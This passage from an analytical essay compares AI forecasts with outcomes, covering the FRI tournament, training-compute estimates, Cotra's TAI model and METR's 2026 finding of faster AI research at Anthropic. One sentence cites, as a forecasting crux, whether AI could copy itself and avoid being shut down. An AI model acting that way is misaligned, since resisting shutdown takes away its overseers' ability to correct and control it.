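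After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Some of the change came from events outside the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that AI would become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

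As in METR's pilot, the groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do than on its consequences. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

FRI also asked participants to find cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points.

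Probability theory helps explain why the reduction was so small. FRI gives examples of informative cruxes for a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic who puts it at 1%. Suppose the crux is the same event for both, and both give it a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimates become 6.2% and 3.4%. If it doesn't, they become 29.7% and 0.4%, which are further apart than before. The average gap, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is still 24 percentage points. Two people who agree on how likely an event is can't expect its outcome to bring them closer on average. They need an event whose probability they also disagree about, and most of the 2030 events in the project explained little of the gap.

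FRI attributes much of the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated.

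Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers became more or less worried by 2030. FRI thinks this is most likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, although they might also simply follow their peers.

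## Whose forecasts have been closer to what happened?

Experts' forecasts about AI have usually been closer than superforecasters', though both groups expected too little progress. The XPT's superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Google had probably spent several times as much on a single run by the end of 2023. Cotra's 2020 forecast of the compute used in the largest run of 2025 was much closer. Across all the subjects FRI has scored, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

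### The cost and size of training runs

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Its summary gives no outcomes for the three compute questions (46 to 48), so any comparison has to use estimates from other sources.

Those estimates depend on how one counts the cost. Epoch AI's $41 million for GPT-4 is slightly above the superforecasters' median and well inside their range of $10 million to $70 million. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, which uses the price of renting the chips, gives $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has a question about the same quantity, *Most expensive AI training run by year*, which gives $178 million as the result for the first year it covers. The superforecasters' median was about a fifth of that,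 and the experts' $60 million was about a third. Metaculus users' median of $128 million was also too low, but the result was inside the middle half of their forecast.

Cotra expected someone to spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, but whether anyone did is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI's two figures for FLOP per dollar differ by a factor of ten, so the estimated cost ranges from $125 million to $1.25 billion. If the chips ran at half their theoretical speed, the cost would double.

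Comparing compute directly avoids most of this problem. Each figure in the table is a forecast budget multiplied by the forecast FLOP per dollar for the same year, then extended at the forecast growth rates.

| Forecast | Largest run | When it reaches 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 4e26 FLOP in 2025 | 2025 |
| Cotra, with her 2022 chip prices | 3.8e27 FLOP in 2025 | Before 2025 |
| Superforecasters, median | 2.5e25 FLOP in 2024 | 2036 |
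| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 1e26 FLOP in 2024 | 2029 |

Cotra's 2020 forecast was very close, but two errors may have cancelled out. If Grok 4 cost $500 million, for example, each dollar bought 1e18 FLOP. Her budget would then have been too high by a factor of 2, and her estimate of FLOP per dollar too low by a factor of 2.5. In 2022 she raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar but largely kept the budget, which made the combined forecast too high by a factor of about 8.

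The superforecasters' median forecasts put a training run of this size eleven years too late, mostly because they underestimated how fast the largest run would grow. Their forecast for 2024 was the same order of magnitude as the compute used to train GPT-4, but they expected the largest run to grow by only about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year.

### Chip prices and algorithms

How far off the superforecasters were about chip prices depends on which of Epoch AI's two estimates for 2023 one uses. If performance per dollar improves by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the higher estimate implies about 5e18 FLOP per dollar in 2024, seven times the superforecasters' median. The lower one implies 5e17, which would make the superforecasters slightly too optimistic.

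The higher estimate describes the chips with the best performance per dollar. It is probably the better match for FRI's question, which asked for the lowest price on a widely used processor. By that estimate, Cotra's revised figure for 2025 was the closest forecast. If the lower estimate is right, the superforecasters' figure was the closest, and Cotra's revised figure was about six times too high.

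Scoring the ImageNet forecasts in the same way would require measuring how much compute it took to match AlexNet in 2024. Historical evidence suggests that both groups were too cautious. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for a given performance in image classification had halved about every nine months, while the OpenAI measurements that FRI's participants used showed it halving every 16 months. At the faster rate, efficiency would improve 256-fold between 2024 and 2030. The superforecasters' median implied a 13-fold improvement, and the experts' high estimate implied a 24-fold one.

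Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of language models improves about threefold to sixfold a year, or 0.48 to 0.78 orders of magnitude. The highest rate in the experts' range was 0.23, and the highest in the superforecasters' was 0.20. Their forecasts were for a different task, but both models of TAI use them to represent progress in general, and they were much too low as a guide to progress in language models.

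### How FRI's participants scored

FRI compared the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
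| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events weren't independent, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. On a typical question, the experts' probability was about three times as high, which is modest evidence in their favour. Even the experts thought most of these results unlikely.

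The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

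Domain experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The AI and climate experts were different people, so one group's optimism can't explain both results, but specialists may generally expect more from the technology they work on. If so, the AI experts' advantage could partly reflect optimism about a field that happened to advance quickly.

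Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. FRI also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Having some knowledge or forecasting skill evidently helped a great deal, but which kind a person had made little difference.

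Individual forecasters still failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but they weren't better than extending the trend.

Extending the right trend would also have predicted training compute well. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020. Doubling that every six months, the rate that later analysis found, gives 3e26 after five years, which is close to the estimate for Grok 4. The 3.4-month doubling time from OpenAI's 2018 analysis gives 6e28, about 120 times the Grok 4 estimate. The XPT teams that rejected the faster trend were right to do so, but they forecast almost no growth instead, which was too low.

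### Scores from other forecasts

An earlier tournament had a different pattern of errors. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, 69 of which had clear outcomes by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each true value fell in Metaculus's forecast distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, about 10% of the true values should fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, half below its median, and so on.

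Prieto found no bias across all the questions combined, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and the number of new research papers. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far off, with the true value more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Metaculus forecasters' overestimates and XPT participants' underestimates were about different kinds of compute. Metaculus's compute questions included the performance per dollar of the best graphics chips and the total computing power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Prieto points out that these supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. A forecaster could overestimate the power of those machines and still underestimate how much OpenAI or Google would spend on a training run.

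The forecasts were also not very good. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across Metaculus. A forecast that treats every allowed value as equally likely scores zero. Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts two years ahead did worse than those less than a year ahead. That is mildly encouraging for short-run forecasting, but two years is a small part of the time until 2050.

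More recent forecasts have also mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

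Todd joined FRI's LEAP panel in August 2025, and his forecasts were higher than most. He expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By his figures, AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average for any of the groups, but AI reached 53% a year before that date.

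He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he put too much weight on a return to the older, slower trend. He also misinterpreted benchmark scores. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as from 10% to 20%, so a steady trend can look slow for a while and then produce very large gains.

Other reports support some of Todd's figures. He writes that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running above $65 billion a year, and The Business Times reported that OpenAI's was above $40 billion. Those two figures add up to slightly more than Todd's total. The FrontierMath comparison is less straightforward because Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026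 to fix errors in 42% of the problems, but the score at the end of 2025 had already beaten Todd's forecast for 2026.

AI researchers had the worst miss in Todd's comparison. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these in September 2026. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it, and Todd warns that validation could take years, so the forecast hasn't conclusively failed.

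*2025 in AI predictions* finds that notable predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, which is nearly the opposite of Todd's conclusion. It acknowledges that people who publish striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. In a survey, everyone on the panel is asked the same questions, including people who would never have volunteered a forecast, so surveys are better evidence of how experts and superforecasters compare. But Todd also chose which results to write about, and his scores mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

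### How much of Cotra's distribution have developers passed?

None of these scores tests a forecast of how much compute TAI needs. One indirect test is to convert the largest known training run, Grok 4, into 2020 terms and see where it falls in Cotra's distribution. Grok 4 came five years after Cotra's base year, so the conversion multiplies its 5e26 FLOP by five years of algorithmic progress. The last column uses the same reconstruction of her distribution as before.

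| Algorithmic progress | Grok 4 in 2020 terms | Cotra's probability that this is enough for TAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates (compute needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years) | 1.3e27 to 2.8e27 FLOP | 5% to 6% |
| Threefold a year | 1.2e29 FLOP | 12% |
| Sixfold a year | 3.9e30 FLOP | 20% |

Assuming growth of threefold to sixfold a year, developers have passed the median of Cotra's lifetime hypothesis (1e28 FLOP) by a factor of 12 to 390. Her median for short horizons is still 2.6 to 80 times higher than what they have reached, and her median for medium horizons is several orders of magnitude above that.

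If nothing yet counts as TAI, someone who accepts the conversion could remove the part of the distribution that developers have already passed. Cotra used the same reasoning in 2020 when she ruled out requirements below the size of AlphaStar's training run. Removing the lowest 12% to 20% raises the median requirement from 3e35 to between about 2.5e36 and 1e37 FLOP.

That would be a strange conclusion to draw from five years in which AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. What AI can do at this level of compute is also evidence. A forecaster who thought that useful research assistance required training over very long horizons should now give that hypothesis less weight, which lowers the median. This second effect is probably larger, although the compute figures don't show how large. Removing the bottom of a very wide distribution raises the median by only about an order of magnitude,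 while the medians of the long-horizon and medium-horizon hypotheses are more than three orders of magnitude apart.

The multiplication is also questionable. Sixfold progress a year compounds to a factor of 7,776 over five years. Applied to GPT-3, that means a developer in 2025 could match the model with about 4e19 FLOP, enough to train a model with half a billion parameters on 13 billion tokens. This seems doubtful, since GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. The gains are probably larger for big models than for small ones, and probably vary by task. If so, no single multiplier converts 2025 compute into 2020 compute.

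Cotra's model also caps progress below these gains for most of its hypotheses. Threefold annual progress for five years exceeds the cap for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, and sixfold annual progress also exceeds the cap for the medium-horizon hypothesis. Either the caps were too low, or much of the measured progress is on particular tasks and doesn't bring TAI closer by the same factor.

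The calculation stops at Grok 4 because no similar estimate seems to exist for the leading closed models of 2026. The general estimate of 3e26 FLOP for the largest runs of 2026 is slightly below the figure for Grok 4, a sign of how uncertain both are. A secret run could also have been larger than either estimate.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The XPT's compute questions provide little information about how AI feeds back into AI research, which METR has since tried to measure at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data, compute figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees.

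thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's conclusions. METR thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

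METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers and only occasionally by working alone.

The public can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

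Infobae reports that METR itself raises some doubts about the result. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

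Employees' estimates are much higher. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, an employee who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

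#### What this means for the acceleration forecasts

METR's figure, a doubling of the old rate of progress, is less than the threefold acceleration over two years that its 2025 pilot survey asked about. If progress ran at twice the old rate for one year, it would have to run at four times the old rate the next year for the two-year average to reach three times.

However, the two comparisons use different baselines. The pilot used 2018 to 2024, while METR's estimate uses March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already improving faster. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that its index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Doubling that faster rate would make progress almost four times as fast as it was before April 2024. This calculation is rough because the earlier part of Epoch AI's index doesn't match the pilot's six-year baseline, and a point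 on the index isn't a fixed amount of effective compute.

Both groups in the pilot expected any speed-up to come from something other than physical compute, and METR found this at Anthropic. If physical compute accounted for half of past growth and is still growing at the old rate, other improvements must now be coming about three times as fast for total growth to be twice as fast.

So the evidence favours the experts' 20% over the superforecasters' 8%, and both may have been too low. But the evidence comes from one company and covers about one year, and the question stays open until the end of 2028.

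Even forecasters known for expecting fast progress were surprised. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's report that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is consistent with counting 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's report was the largest reason for the change, so these forecasts aren't independent support for the report's findings.

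### Why short-run accuracy says little about 2050 or 2100

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI had hoped that accurate short-run forecasters would share a view of the long run, but trusting only the most accurate participants would still leave the same range of opinions about 2100.

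One reason is that forecasters who agree about the next few years can still disagree widely about what comes later. Suppose two people expect the same growth in training budgets, but one puts the eventual limit at $16 billion and the other at $1.7 trillion, roughly the ends of Epoch AI's range. With Epoch AI's formula for slowing growth near a limit, their forecasts differ by less than 2% when the trend reaches $500 million, so nothing that happened in 2024 could show which of them was right. When the trend reaches $1 trillion, one predicts a budget of $16 billion and the other about $760 billion.

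The short-run questions also test different knowledge from what a forecast of TAI in 2070 requires. A forecaster can predict benchmark scores well by extending a trend, but the 2070 forecast depends on how much compute TAI needs, whether investors keep paying, and how quickly the economy changes. None of the 38 outcomes provides much evidence about those factors.

Spending is an exception because FRI asked for the largest amount anyone would have spent on an experiment by a given date, and that amount can only rise. The superforecasters' median for 2030 was about $100 million. The $178 million listed on Metaculus already exceeds that, though not their median 95th percentile of $250 million. Their median for 2050 was about $300 million. At 1e18 FLOP per dollar, Grok 4 would have cost more than that, in which case developers passed the 2050 forecast 25 years early.

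Early outcomes can't disprove a forecast that is too high in the same way. If nobody spends $10 billion on a training run by 2030, a forecast of $100 billion for 2040 could still come true. FRI can next compare short-run with longer-run accuracy in 2030, when more of the XPT's questions will have outcomes.
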